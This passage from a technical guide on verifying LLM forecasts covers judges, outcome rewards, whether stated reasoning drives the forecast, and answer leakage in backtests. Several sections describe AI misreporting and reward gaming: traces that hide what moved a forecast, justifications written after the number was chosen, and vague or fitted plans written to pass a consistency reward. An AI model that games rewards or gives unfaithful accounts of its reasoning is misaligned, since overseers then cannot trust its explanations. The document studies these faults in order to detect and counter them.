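For training data, the operator can apply the outcome score first and let the judge choose only among candidates that pass. With a limit of 1.0 gigawatt, the forecast with the holiday story is rejected before judging because it missed by 1.8 gigawatts. If a composite score is more convenient, the operator can use the formula above to limit the judge's weight. Setting ΔA to 0.125 and ΔJ to 1 gives a maximum weight of 0.11, which ensures that even the largest possible gap in the judge's scores can't outweigh an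 extra half gigawatt of error. This guarantee fails for errors beyond 4 gigawatts, where the accuracy score stops falling.

The gate lets through traces whose forecasts were accurate by luck. The judge can also still favor detail among the traces that pass, so training will continue to push the model toward longer explanations.

Whichever remedy the operator chooses, the operator needs to test the judge on resolved questions, comparing candidates within each question. For each week of the past year, the operator can rank the eight candidates by the judge's score and by error, calculate the rank correlation, and then average the 52 results. If the scores are unrelated to accuracy, one week's correlation has a standard deviation of about 0.38, and the average of 52 independent weeks has one of about 0.05. A true correlation of 0.2 would therefore be easy to detect, while one of 0.1 would be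 indistinguishable from chance about half the time. Repeating the calculation with trace length in place of the judge's score would show whether the judge predicts accuracy any better than a word count does.

The operator can go further and fit the judge to the outcomes, as Karvetski and colleagues did, so that past results determine how much each trait counts. But they had 55,000 forecasts on 368 questions, and 52 weeks of data could support only a few weights. Any such measurement also goes out of date when the operator trains the forecasting model on the judge's scores. The model will write more of whatever the judge rewards, and a trait that once accompanied good forecasts may appear in all its forecasts, good or bad.

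## When the stated reasoning and the final number disagree

Scoring a plan makes sense only if the forecast depends on it, and there are two ways it might not. First, the number can contradict the text. For example, a plan might call for a 10 percent rise from 44 gigawatts, which gives 48.4, while the forecast is 42.8. Second, the reasoning can be unused, meaning that the number agrees with the text but the text didn't produce it. For example, the model might arrive at 42.3 while reading the question and then write plausible reasoning that leads to that figure.

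A careful reader can find a contradiction in a single candidate. Detecting unused reasoning takes an experiment on the model, because the model could have produced the same words and the same number whether or not it used the reasoning. Unused reasoning still matters to the grid operator. If the government moves Thursday's holiday to another week, the operator would like to delete the holiday from the plan and adjust the forecast to match, which doesn't work if the holiday never affected the forecast.

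### Why outcome rewards fix neither fault

An outcome reward depends only on the forecast and the outcome. Suppose all eight candidates forecast 42.3, but four of their plans predict a fall from 44 and the other four predict a rise. All eight get the same reward, so every advantage is zero, and training doesn't make the plans that predict a rise less common. When the forecasts differ, GRPO applies one advantage to each whole trace, including any sentences that conflict with the number.

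The score puts some indirect pressure on the model to make its final number follow from its reasoning. If working through the holiday in writing improves the forecast, candidates that do so and then follow their own plan will score higher on average. But a model that forecasts equally well straight from the question won't score higher for making its trace match its number.

### Checking a plan against a short series

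Software or a judge can look for contradictions by comparing each claim in the plan with the forecast values. The comparison should cover direction, size and timing. Suppose one of the operator's candidates forecasts next week's seven daily averages with this plan: next Monday will match this Monday, the end of the heat wave will lower each daily average from Tuesday onward by 4 percent from the same day this week, and Thursday's holiday will lower that day's average by a further 3 percent.

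| Day | This week | What the plan implies | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 44.0 | 44.0 | 44.0 |
| Tuesday | 44.6 | 42.8 | 42.8 |
| Wednesday | 45.0 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Thursday | 45.2 | 42.1 | 43.4 |
| Friday | 44.8 | 43.0 | 41.7 |
| Saturday | 42.4 | 40.7 | 40.7 |
| Sunday | 42.0 | 40.3 | 40.3 |

The forecast has the right direction, since every value from Tuesday on is below this week's. It also has the right size for the heat effect, which is 4 percent on each of the four days without a holiday adjustment in either column. But Thursday's forecast is only 4 percent below this week's value, while Friday's is 7 percent below, so the model has applied the holiday a day late. If the plan is exactly right, this mistake causes an error of 1.3 gigawatts on both Thursday and Friday. Checking the weekly average would not reveal it, because both columns average 42.3.

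The operator also has to choose a tolerance. A limit of half a gigawatt per day catches the misplaced holiday, but a limit of 1.5 gigawatts misses it. The operator can test a tolerance by pairing each plan with another candidate's forecast. If most of these mismatched pairs pass, the tolerance is too loose.

Vaguer plans need a language model to interpret them, and it can misread them. *STRIDE* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which Gemini-3.1-Pro forecasts Amazon's share price over seven trading days in 2019. Its plan starts the closing price at about $95.00 and adds $0.30 a day, plus a repeating seasonal component taken from late May and early June. The judge gave the forecast 1 out of 5 for consistency because the price fell from $90 to $84 in that earlier period, while the forecast rose to nearly $98. But the plan reuses the seasonal component from those dates,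 not the prices. Seven daily increases bring $95.00 to $97.10 before any seasonal adjustment, so a forecast near $98 could well follow from the plan.

### Following a plan that is wrong

The TFRBench ratings from Ahamed and colleagues show that a forecast can match its stated reasoning and still be wrong. On the solar data, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 4.53 out of 5 for consistency between reasoning and numbers, but only 2.32 for correctness about trend and season. Its averages over all ten datasets were similar, at 4.21 and 2.30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less consistent on the solar data, at 3.36, but more correct, at 3.06. Choosing between the two models by consistency on this dataset would have favored Gemini, even though it described the trend and season less accurately.

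In a traffic forecast published with STRIDE, the plan was to keep the trend flat and repeat the same 24-hour pattern for four days. The forecast followed the plan exactly and got 5 out of 5 for consistency, but only 2 for correctness, because two of the days were a weekend, when the morning rush hour disappears.

Contradictions were common on TFRBench's Bitbrains dataset of computer workloads. When models had to predict events before forecasting, Gemini-2.5-Pro's consistency score there fell from 3.85 to 1.32, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 2.51 to 1.54.

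### Forecasting from the text alone

Another test is to remove the final number from the trace, give the trace to a second model, and ask it for a forecast. If the second model arrives at about the same number, the trace contains enough information to produce it.

The second model may reach a similar forecast without the trace, though, so the test needs a control in which it sees only the question. Suppose it forecasts 43.8 gigawatts from the question alone and 42.5 after reading the trace, and the original candidate forecast 42.3. The trace then accounts for 1.3 of the 1.5 gigawatts between the second model's question-only forecast and the candidate's. If the second model had already forecast 42.4 from the question alone, we could learn almost nothing about the trace from the match.

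Two steps in TFRBench's pipeline resemble this test, but neither isolates the text's contribution. The forecasting agent receives the trace along with the history, the dataset description, and precomputed trends and seasonal patterns, so it could produce a reasonable forecast even when the trace is poor. The final check on the shortened trace tests whether the new forecast is accurate, not whether it matches the old one.

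Even with the control, the test shows only that the text could have led to the number. A model that chose 42.3 first and then wrote a good argument for it would pass easily.

### Changing the evidence

To find out whether the model used its stated reasoning, the researcher has to change something and run the model again. One method is to change the evidence in the prompt and check whether the trace and the forecast change consistently. For example, if the researcher deletes a holiday from the calendar and the forecast rises, the new trace should no longer mention a holiday effect.

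Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, ran this test on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model trained by reinforcement learning to forecast news events. It reads a question and several news articles, then gives a short answer, such as a name or a place, and the probability that the answer is right. For 354 questions, the researchers removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They averaged the stated probability over three runs of each prompt. They measured the change in reasoning by comparing the wording of the traces with and without the article, after allowing for differences between runs of the same prompt.

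Changes in wording and changes in probability were only weakly correlated (rank correlation 0.22). The probability moved by more than 5 percentage points in 460 comparisons, and in 107 of these (23 percent) the wording changed no more than it would have by chance. Sarfati and colleagues treat these 107 as cases where an article influenced the forecast and the reasoning concealed that influence.

Some of the 107 may be noise, meaning that the forecast moved by chance and there was no influence to disclose in the trace. The experiment allows for variation between runs in the wording, but uses a fixed threshold of 5 points for the probability, and an average of three runs is not very stable. If the stated probability had a standard deviation of 6.6 points between runs of the same prompt, about 35 percent of comparisons would pass the threshold even if the articles had no effect, which is the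 same share that passed in the experiment.

Other errors could make 23 percent too low. Removing an article can change the wording of the trace without changing its argument, and the measure counts that as a change in reasoning. The measure can also miss changes in the forecast, because the stated probability refers to the model's own answer. If removing an article makes the model switch from one name to another, each at 50 percent, the measured effect is zero. The experiment gives good evidence that wording is a poor guide to what moved the forecast, but 23 percent is a rough estimate of how often the trace omits an influence.

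The researchers then added evidence instead of removing it. For each of 489 questions, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote one misleading article, and a judge recorded whether the traces cited it. On 81.2 percent of the questions, the forecast followed the false article and the traces cited it. On 14.7 percent, the traces mentioned the article but the forecast did not follow it. Of the questions where the article affected the forecast, 12 (2.9 percent) had no trace that mentioned it.

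Sarfati and colleagues point out that the two rates aren't comparable because they have different denominators. The standards of disclosure also differ. In the second experiment, a single citation in any of three runs counted as disclosure, even if the trace understated the article's effect on the forecast. Counting runs separately raises the undisclosed share to 3.8 percent. For a forecaster, the more worrying result may be how readily the model treated a false article as true.

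### Reading the model's internal state

Sarfati and colleagues also looked for influences that the model's text leaves out. They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) as input, to estimate the chance that the model's answer would be right. For each change in the evidence, they compared the shift in the probe's estimate with the shift in the stated probability.

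Across all 1,792 changes, removals and additions together, the probe's shift and the shift in the stated probability had a rank correlation of 0.57 and went in the same direction 84 percent of the time. In the 107 cases where the wording hadn't changed, they went in the same direction 78.5 percent of the time. The probe's shift averaged 0.065 in those cases, compared with 0.088 in other cases with similar changes in the stated probability.

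The researchers call the probe a lie detector, but it can't identify a misleading trace by itself. It shifts when the forecast shifts, whether or not the trace accounts for the change, and the stated probability already shows that the forecast has moved. The suspicious cases are those where the forecast moves but the wording stays the same. The correlation of 0.57 also isn't directly comparable with the 0.22 for wording, because the 0.57 includes the false articles, which usually had an obvious effect, while the 0.22 covers only removals.

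The probe is more clearly useful for estimating confidence. On test questions, its expected calibration error was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. The two were about equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, since each gave the right answer the higher value about 76 percent of the time. The probe was better calibrated because it learned from outcomes how confident to be, and a fixed correction fitted to the stated probabilities might achieve the same. In a separate test on mathematics, with a model already trained for calibration, such a correction had a slightly lower calibration error than the probe, 0.125 against 0.143.

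### Answers fixed before the reasoning starts

A more direct way to test whether a model uses its reasoning is to prevent it from reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues gave a larger, 32-billion-parameter model from the same family an empty reasoning section and made it answer immediately. They compared these answers with the ones it gave after reasoning freely, using ten runs of each.

The model's immediate answer matched its most common reasoned answer on 67 percent of test questions, and on 64 and 56 percent of questions in two sets from a different news source. Reasoning barely changed the model's confidence, and the probabilities with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the main test. Reasoning raised accuracy by 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4 percent of the time and made the model more certain of the same wrong answer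 72 percent of the time.

Even the mismatches may have little to do with reasoning. Single reasoned runs of the 8-billion-parameter model matched that model's most common answer at most 66 percent of the time, so a second reasoned run might not have agreed with the first any more often than the immediate answer did.

These results give reason to worry that a model may not use its written reasoning, but they may not fully apply to numerical forecasts. The answer to a news question is often a name in one of the articles, which the model can pick out while reading. The seven daily averages in the table above depend on several percentages applied to different days, so written steps may matter more, as they do in long arithmetic. The operator can easily repeat the experiment by asking for immediate forecasts on past weeks and comparing them with the reasoned ones.

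### Editing and swapping the trace

The remaining approach keeps the question fixed and changes the trace. The researcher can edit one claim, or replace the whole trace with one from another question, and then have the model complete the forecast. If the number stays the same, the model isn't using the part that changed.

The system in *TimeOmni-o1* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows this test. A language model reads the series along with text about an event, such as a heat-wave alert, and writes a trace. The trace ends with an instruction that gives the timing, direction, shape and strength of the event's effect on the series. The system compresses the language model's hidden states (its activations for each token), including those for the trace, and feeds them into every layer of Chronos-2, the time-series foundation model that produces the numbers.

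Zhang and colleagues had a language-model judge score the traces from 1 to 5 on two measures. The relevant one is "supportiveness", which is how well a trace supports the model's own output. The other, "consistency", compares a trace with a reference trace for the same question, not with the output. For forecasts, supportiveness averaged 3.26, and it fell to 2.53 when the researchers paired each trace with the forecast for another question. For written answers, the corresponding averages were 4.72 and 1.45, a much wider gap. On average, the forecasting traces fit their own numbers better than another question's, but many would fit other numbers almost as well. The researchers didn't compare the judge's scores with human ratings.

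They recognize that a trace can support an output without having produced it. For written answers, they argue that traces invented afterward would support wrong answers as strongly as right ones. Supportiveness was instead 4.90 for right answers and 4.43 for wrong ones. This argument is weak because wrong answers come more often from hard questions, and an explanation invented for a hard question would probably also be less convincing.

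The editing test is better, and it shows that Chronos-2 does use the instruction. The researchers replaced the instruction's statement of strength with five others, from lowest to highest, and generated a forecast for each. The rank correlation between the statements and the forecasts was 0.74, compared with zero by chance, and the forecasts moved in the right direction 97 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

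The figures measure order and direction but not size, so an edit that moved forecast demand by 0.1 gigawatts would count as much as one that moved it by 5. The researchers also edited only the instruction, not the reasoning that leads up to it, so it remains unknown whether the forecast depends on that reasoning. An otherwise identical system trained without traces had a forecast error about 6 percent higher, which suggests that the reasoning helps. But the traces could have helped by teaching the model during training, whether or not it relies on them when it forecasts.

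### STRIDE's displayed reasoning comes after the fork

STRIDE, by the team behind TFRBench, also joins a language model to a time-series foundation model. The text it displays, however, has no route to the numbers. It makes a forecast as follows:

1. A large language model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, reads the history and writes a draft plan.
2. A small language model, Gemma-3-4B, reads a prompt containing the history, some summary statistics and the draft. The software averages its hidden states for the prompt into a single vector, h.
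3. A trained matrix W converts this vector into one that Chronos-2 can use, e = hW, and the software places it in front of the series.
4. Chronos-2 reads both and produces the forecast.
5. Meanwhile, Gemma-3-4B writes out a refined plan, which is the reasoning the user sees.

If the software skipped step 5, every number would stay the same. The displayed plan and the forecast may still agree because both come from the same prompt. Training also encourages agreement, since it adjusts Gemma-3-4B both to write good reference traces and to supply vectors that make Chronos-2 more accurate. But a user who found a mistake in the displayed plan couldn't conclude that the forecast contained it.

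To find out whether the reasoning matters, Ahamed and colleagues swapped the reasoning texts between samples on five datasets. They also fine-tuned Chronos-2 without any reasoning. The MASE was:

| Dataset | Fine-tuned without reasoning | Swapped reasoning | Own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 0.996 | 0.985 | 0.315 |
| BizITObs (computer services) | 0.523 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| KDD Cup (air quality) | 1.045 | 0.832 | 0.721 |
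| US births | 0.631 | 0.834 | 0.627 |
| Store sales | 0.743 | 0.816 | 0.738 |

Replacing the right text with the wrong text removed almost all of the improvement on the solar data, about a third of it on KDD Cup, and almost none of it on BizITObs. On births and sales, the wrong text gave worse results than no text.

A small effect could mean that Chronos-2 is not using the draft, or that the drafts for similar series are so alike that swapping them changes little. The prompt also contains the series itself, so the vector can carry useful information about the history whatever the draft contains. In a further control, the researchers replaced the vector with one made from a short description of the dataset. This control did worse than STRIDE on four datasets but better on births, where its MASE was 0.525.

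The large effect on the solar data is also hard to interpret. STRIDE lowered Chronos-2's MASE by about two-thirds there, but only from 0.698 to 0.674 on the benchmark as a whole. The larger gain could come from unusually good reasoning in the draft, or from Gemini-3.1-Pro recalling later values of a public dataset. Swapping would eliminate the benefit in both cases, so it can't distinguish between them.

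The paper describes the swap as a test of whether matching matters "during adaptation", which suggests that the researchers trained a separate version on mismatched texts. That version would have learned to disregard unreliable text. The result would then show that training on matched text helps, but not that the finished system responds when someone changes its draft. Swapping the drafts only at forecast time would show whether it does.

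In either case, the swap experiment tests text that can reach Chronos-2. The draft can reach it through the prompt but the displayed plan can't, so the experiment gives no evidence that the displayed plan produced the forecast.

Ahamed and colleagues cite STRIDE's high consistency scores as evidence that its design keeps the narrative and the numbers aligned. However, Gemini-3.1-Pro reformatted the outputs before the judge read them, which makes the scores harder to interpret. In the traffic case, the judge praises the text for predicting the same peaks as the forecast: 0.147 on weekdays and 0.038 and 0.027 on the weekend. The published trace gives only ranges, 0.14 to 0.15 for weekdays and 0.025 to 0.04 for the weekend. If Gemini had access to the forecast when it reformatted the outputs, it could have added the exact values to the text.

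### How a model can satisfy a consistency reward

Since outcome rewards don't address either fault, an obvious remedy is to reward consistency as well:

R = (1 − w) × A + w × C.

This is the earlier composite score with a consistency check, C, in place of the judge. It discourages contradictions, but a model can earn the reward without connecting its reasoning to its forecast.

The simplest way to pass the check is to write vague plans. "Demand should stay within its usual summer range, with risks on both sides" fits every forecast from 41.2 to 47.0. Suppose a precise plan, such as a 4 percent fall from 44, passes only 90 percent of the time because the model sometimes makes mistakes converting it into numbers. The vague plan always passes, so it earns a higher average reward.

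To counter this, the software can also test each plan against the other candidates' forecasts and subtract the share that pass. The vague plan then scores 1 − 1 = 0. If one of the seven other forecasts fits the precise plan, that plan scores 0.9 − 0.14, or about 0.76. This subtraction can make a large difference. When Zhang and colleagues scored traces for supportiveness, traces paired with another question's forecast got about two-thirds as many points above the minimum score of 1 as they did with their own.

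Subtracting doesn't help when the model writes precise text to fit a number it has already chosen. For example, it can choose 47.0, write that the heat will last and raise demand by 7 percent, and pass. The combined reward may encourage this. A model can remove a contradiction by changing either the number or the text, but changing a good number lowers A, while changing the text does not. Once the model can forecast well without its reasoning, the easiest way to earn the reward is therefore to write better justifications.

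When the forecast does change, it can become less accurate. The candidate whose plan called for 48.4 gigawatts forecast 42.8. If demand turns out to be 43.0 and A again falls from 1 to 0 as the error grows to 4 gigawatts, that candidate has A = 0.95 and C = 0. A second candidate that follows the same plan and forecasts 48.4 has A = 0 and C = 1, so it gets the higher reward when w is above 0.49.

A better design would apply the outcome score to the plan. A second model, kept fixed during training, reads the plan and makes a forecast g(s), and the reward is −(g(s) − y)². A plan then earns a high reward only if the second model can use it to forecast accurately. The plan must not contain the final number, or the second model would copy it.

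### Steps that software can carry out

The operator can rule out contradictions by having the model write its plan as a list of adjustments and having software calculate the forecast from it. The plan in the table above would become a starting level for each day, −4 percent from Tuesday for the heat, and −3 percent on Thursday for the holiday. The model wouldn't write the seven values itself, so the holiday adjustment could land on the wrong day only if the plan named the wrong day.

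TimeOmni-o1's instructions give the start and end of the affected period as positions in the series, which software can check exactly. But they describe strength in phrases such as "close to its usual peak level", which are open to interpretation, though they don't require the language model to guess a precise figure.

Explicit steps guarantee that the number follows from the plan, but the model may still have chosen the steps to fit a total it had already reached. The operator can test for this by removing the holiday from the calendar and running the question again. The holiday step should disappear, the heat step should stay at 4 percent, and the weekly average should rise from 42.3 to 42.5 gigawatts. If the heat step grows to 4.5 percent and the average stays at 42.3, the model has probably fitted its steps to the total. This 0.2-gigawatt difference is small compared with the variation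 between runs, so the operator would have to average many runs with and without the holiday.

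## Testing whether the verifier improved the forecasts

The grid operator now has a judge that picks one of eight candidates each week. To find out whether this helps, the operator has to compare the judge's picks with the forecasts available without it.

### A procedure to fix in advance

1. Choose the questions and the rule for resolving each one before running any model. Include a question only if its outcome would be available by the scoring date whichever way it went.
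2. Set the date limit. Every test outcome should be later than the training data of the forecasting model and the judge, and later than any outcomes used to tune either.
3. Save one set of evidence for each question, all of it from before the forecast date, and give the same set to every method.
4. Choose the main score, the score for a missing forecast and the smallest gain that would matter. Calculate how many questions it takes to detect that gain.
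5. Sample the eight candidates once, and use the same eight for every method that needs candidates.
6. On each question, subtract the error of the judge's pick from the error of each comparison method. Average these differences and calculate a confidence interval.
7. Run the test once. If the judge changes afterward, test it on new questions.

The safest way to test whether the verifier improved the forecasts is to record the forecasts and verifier scores while the questions are still open, then wait for the outcomes. Most researchers use past events instead.

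### How outcomes leak into tests on past events

The choice of questions can leak answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a 2025 test of resolved questions includes this one, the answer must be no, because a yes could not have come before 2026. The paper reports that at least 3.8 percent of the questions in Halawi and colleagues' dataset had resolved early in a similar way.

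Questions written from old news have a related flaw, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. Paleka and colleagues fine-tuned a small 2021 model on one such dataset and gave it no articles. It answered up to 80 percent of the four-choice questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Running a weak model like this takes little compute and can show whether the questions' wording reveals their answers.

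Search results can also leak outcomes. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's filter for pages from before a given date to collect about 100 pages for each of 393 resolved questions. For 71 percent of the questions, at least one page contained strong evidence of the outcome, and for 41 percent, at least one page stated it outright. The leaks included a missile database that had gained new entries since 2017 and a 2016 article with a sidebar about a 2023 launch. Other pages had the wrong date. An omission could also leak the outcome, as when a timeline of US-Iran conflict up to 2025 mentioned no war.

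On 93 questions with at least one page that stated the answer, a model's Brier score was 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read the pages with strong or direct leaks. El Lahib and colleagues chose these 93 questions because they had leaks, so the average effect over all questions would be smaller.

Correct dates don't fully solve the problem, because today's search engine still chooses and ranks the old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with a date limit of 2020 and got prominent results about US politics, an association that arose from the events of January 2021.

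### Filtering and freezing the evidence

Afifi and colleagues filter search results in three layers. The first blocks prediction-market sites and known copies of them. The second checks publication dates and removes later pages and lines containing later facts. The third uses a language model to screen each remaining result, which can catch undated pages and indirect hints. The model they chose, Claude Haiku, made no mistakes on their labeled test cases, while the four alternatives tended to drop valid pages. None of the layers corrects the search engine's ranking.

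Anyone who uses such a filter should check a random sample of what it lets through. *OracleProto* (2026) reports an audit of 10,000 search results that had passed its filter, and 137 of them (1.37 percent) still leaked. The share of forecasts affected would be higher, because a forecaster reads many results. If each forecast used 20 results and the leaks were independent, about 24 percent of forecasts would include at least one leak.

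Saving search results while the questions are still open avoids the problem. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved results from four search services every two days for 150 prediction-market questions. When they repeated the same searches after the questions resolved, with date filters, the results came close to stating the outcome for up to 92 percent of the questions. Changing the search service moved a model's Brier score by as much as 0.043, more than the spread across the models they tested. It is therefore unfair to compare a judge tested with one service to an average of candidates that used another.

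*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* uses monthly snapshots of news and stops retrieval a month before each question resolves. This is less likely to leak the outcome than live search, but it withholds recent news that a real forecaster would have. The grid operator needs to save the demand figures as first published and the weather forecasts issued at the time, not the weather that followed.

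### Leaks through the models' memory

A model may also remember the outcome from its training. Developers publish cutoff dates for training data, but Paleka and colleagues warn that these are guidelines and recommend the release date as the safe limit. (A system prompt that the developer updates later can still leak.)

Even a vague memory of the outcome can distort a test. Suppose a model would forecast 0.4 without that memory, the event happened, and the memory moves the forecast halfway to 1. The Brier score falls from 0.36 to 0.09, which is three quarters of the possible improvement. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that, in general, moving a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome removes a fraction w(2 − w) of its Brier score.

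They also trained two copies of a model on the same documents about resolved questions, but included the outcomes in only one copy's documents. Training on one document per question that stated the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, and training on sixteen improved it by about 0.04. Accidentally leaving one such news story per question in the training data could therefore improve the score as much as many verifiers might.

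Zhang and Stadie show that comparing scores on questions from before and after the training cutoff, a common check for memorization, is unreliable because a model's training data is legitimately more informative about the period near its cutoff. They tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after the models' cutoffs, so none could have memorized an outcome. Four still did significantly better on the older half of the questions.

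Leakage through the judge is especially easy to mistake for skill at selecting forecasts. If the forecasting model has memorized outcomes, all its candidates improve, and so do their average and a random pick from them. When only the judge has memorized outcomes, the candidates are unaffected, but the judge can give the highest score to the one closest to the truth. The leak then improves only the judge's pick, as real selection skill would.

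A second judge, with a training cutoff before all the test questions, can help measure leakage. Suppose the first judge's advantage over averaging is 0.03 smaller on questions after its cutoff than on those before it. If the second judge's advantage shrinks by 0.02 between the same two sets, the remaining 0.01 is an estimate of leakage. This assumes that a question's age affects both judges similarly. Zhang and Stadie used the much older GPT-3.5-Turbo as the control for a modern model, which made leakage look larger.

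### The comparisons that credit the verifier

| Comparison | What beating it shows |
|---|---|
| One random candidate | The verifier's scores contain some information about accuracy |
| Average or median of the same candidates | Selection is better than combining the forecasts |
| Same model without written reasoning | Writing and selecting traces is worth the extra cost |
| Naive seasonal forecast | The system predicts more than the usual pattern |
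| Time-series foundation model | The system is better than a numerical specialist |
| Market price, for events | The system adds to what traders already know |

The operator can make the first comparison without drawing a candidate at random, because the expected error of a random pick is the average of the eight candidates' errors. A random pick is easy to beat. In the earlier example with four forecasts, a judge that picked 44.6 gigawatts would have a squared error of 2.6, better than the random pick's 5.6 but worse than the average forecast's 0.6, so only the second comparison shows that the judge was a poor choice.

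The model without written reasoning should also get eight attempts, with its forecasts averaged. Otherwise, the operator can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of extra sampling. If the operator used the verifier to select training data, the test should also include a model trained on randomly selected traces.

For event forecasts, the result depends heavily on when they are compared with the market price. Lee, Mostafa and Shastri (2026), in *TimeSeek*, compared ten models' forecasts with prices on 150 markets at five points between opening and closing. They used the Brier skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the model's Brier score to the market's, so a positive score means the model beat the market. Claude Opus 4.5 scored +0.167 just after opening and −0.829 just before closing.

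The model also scored +0.301 when the price was near 50 percent but −0.692 when the price was near 0 or 100. Someone who chose the dates or questions after seeing these results could make the model look better or worse than the market. The study gives no confidence intervals. Its searches also relied on date filtering, so some of the early advantage may come from leaks.

The model and the judge shouldn't see the market price, even quoted in an article, because models' forecasts tend to follow it. If the evidence is incomplete, even a perfect judge could not close the whole gap between the model and the market. Where models were furthest behind the market, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misreading.

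### Language models against numerical models

The foundation-model comparison matters most when there is no useful text. In the STRIDE paper, Ahamed and colleagues tested Chronos-2 and Gemini-3.1-Pro on the ten TFRBench datasets. "In-domain" datasets resemble those used to train STRIDE, so the label doesn't describe how Chronos-2 or Gemini-3.1-Pro was trained.

| Average MASE | Chronos-2 | Gemini-3.1-Pro |
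|---|---|---|
| Five in-domain datasets | 0.765 | 0.854 |
| Five other datasets | 0.778 | 1.408 |

Gemini's error was 12 percent higher than Chronos-2's on the first group and 81 percent higher on the second. Gemini had the lower MASE only on the electricity-use dataset. A verifier choosing among Gemini's forecasts would have to cut the error by about 10 percent on the first group and 45 percent on the second to match Chronos-2, and the language model would cost much more to run. For series like these, a numerical model is the sensible default, with a language model added only if it lowers the error further.

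Comparing Gemini only with ARIMA, a weaker, classical statistical baseline, would have reversed the conclusion, because ARIMA averaged 0.939 on the first group and 1.788 on the second, and Gemini beat it on both. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it. Neither result rules out a benefit from informative text, such as the notices in the Context-is-Key tasks.

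A single dataset can also distort the averages. TimesFM-2.5, another foundation model, had an average MASE of 1.343 on the in-domain group, but 0.829 without Bitbrains, the computer workloads dataset, where its MASE was 3.401. Its mean absolute error on Bitbrains was slightly lower than Chronos-2's, although its MASE was nearly five times as high. This is probably because a few series have almost no past variation, which makes their MASE unstable. Reporting the result for every dataset and the median along with the average would reveal such cases.

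### How many questions the test needs

Suppose the operator wants to detect an improvement of 0.01 in Brier score. The calculation uses the difference between the two methods on each question, because both face the same outcome and much of the luck cancels out. If these paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, the number of independent questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.01² ≈ 1,760.

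The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and the 0.84 gives 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gain. The standard deviation would be about 0.15 if the two methods' forecasts differed by 15 percentage points on questions with even odds.

Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of questions needed. Detecting a gain of 0.03 takes about 200 questions. Afifi and colleagues had 265, but would have needed about 44,000 to detect the gap of 0.002 between their model and Claude Opus 4.5. With the 144 scored questions in ForecastGym, the smallest gain a test could reliably detect is about 0.035.

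Correlated questions add less information. If they come in groups of m, and the paired differences within a group have correlation ρ, the required number is multiplied by

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

For seven daily questions about the same week with a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 4. The operator would need about 7,060 questions, which would take 19 years to collect at seven a week. Forecasting quantities is more practical. If the judge lowers the average absolute error by 0.2 gigawatts and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.8, 125 independent weeks are enough. Some series are too short to detect even large effects. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), about models that read central-bank statements, concludes that comparing accuracy with and without a suspect model takes more data than a macroeconomic series provides.

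The confidence interval should also allow for correlation. Zhang and Stadie use a cluster bootstrap, which repeatedly draws whole groups of questions at random, with replacement, and recalculates the result each time. They group questions by source and month. The operator could draw whole weeks, or whole months if heat waves last longer than a week.

Resampling cannot correct for a test period dominated by one event. Paleka and colleagues describe forecasters who predict 2025 politics from 2023. A forecaster who treats a single election result as certain may do very well or very badly on dozens of related questions, while a calibrated forecaster scores in between and never ranks first. Similarly, a judge that always favored candidates predicting lasting heat would score very well after a hot summer, and an operator who tried ten judges and kept the one with the best score might well choose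 it. The remedy is to test in several separate periods, with a new forecast date for each.

### Splitting a gain into calibration and discrimination

A verifier can improve probabilities by correcting their general level of confidence or by sorting likely events from unlikely ones. The first is calibration and the second is discrimination. To separate them, group the forecasts by value. For group k, let n(k) be the number of questions, f(k) the forecast and o(k) the share of events that happened. With N questions and an overall share of ō,

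Brier = Σ (n(k)/N)(f(k) − o(k))² − Σ (n(k)/N)(o(k) − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first term is the calibration error. The second measures discrimination, and a higher value lowers the Brier score. The third depends only on the questions. The formula is exact if all forecasts in a group are equal and approximate otherwise. Suppose half the forecasts are high and half are low, and half of all the events happen:

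| | Without verifier | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High and low forecasts | 80%, 20% | 60%, 40% | 80%, 20% |
| Events that happened | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 70%, 30% |
| Calibration error | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Discrimination | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Brier score | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.22 |

Verifier A's gain comes entirely from better calibration. A fixed formula fitted on earlier questions could achieve the same gain by moving every forecast toward 50 percent. The operator should mainly care whether a gain like verifier B's remains after both methods are corrected this way. For forecasts of quantities, a similar check is to subtract each method's average past error from its forecasts before comparing them.

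Calibration alone is a poor target. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, 100 cardinals are candidates for pope, and a forecaster who gives each a 1 percent chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives 10 percent to each of five favorites, including the eventual winner, and 0.5 percent to each of the rest. The second forecaster has a higher calibration error (0.0005 versus 0) but also higher discrimination (0.0019 versus 0), and so a better Brier score (0.0085 versus 0.0099).

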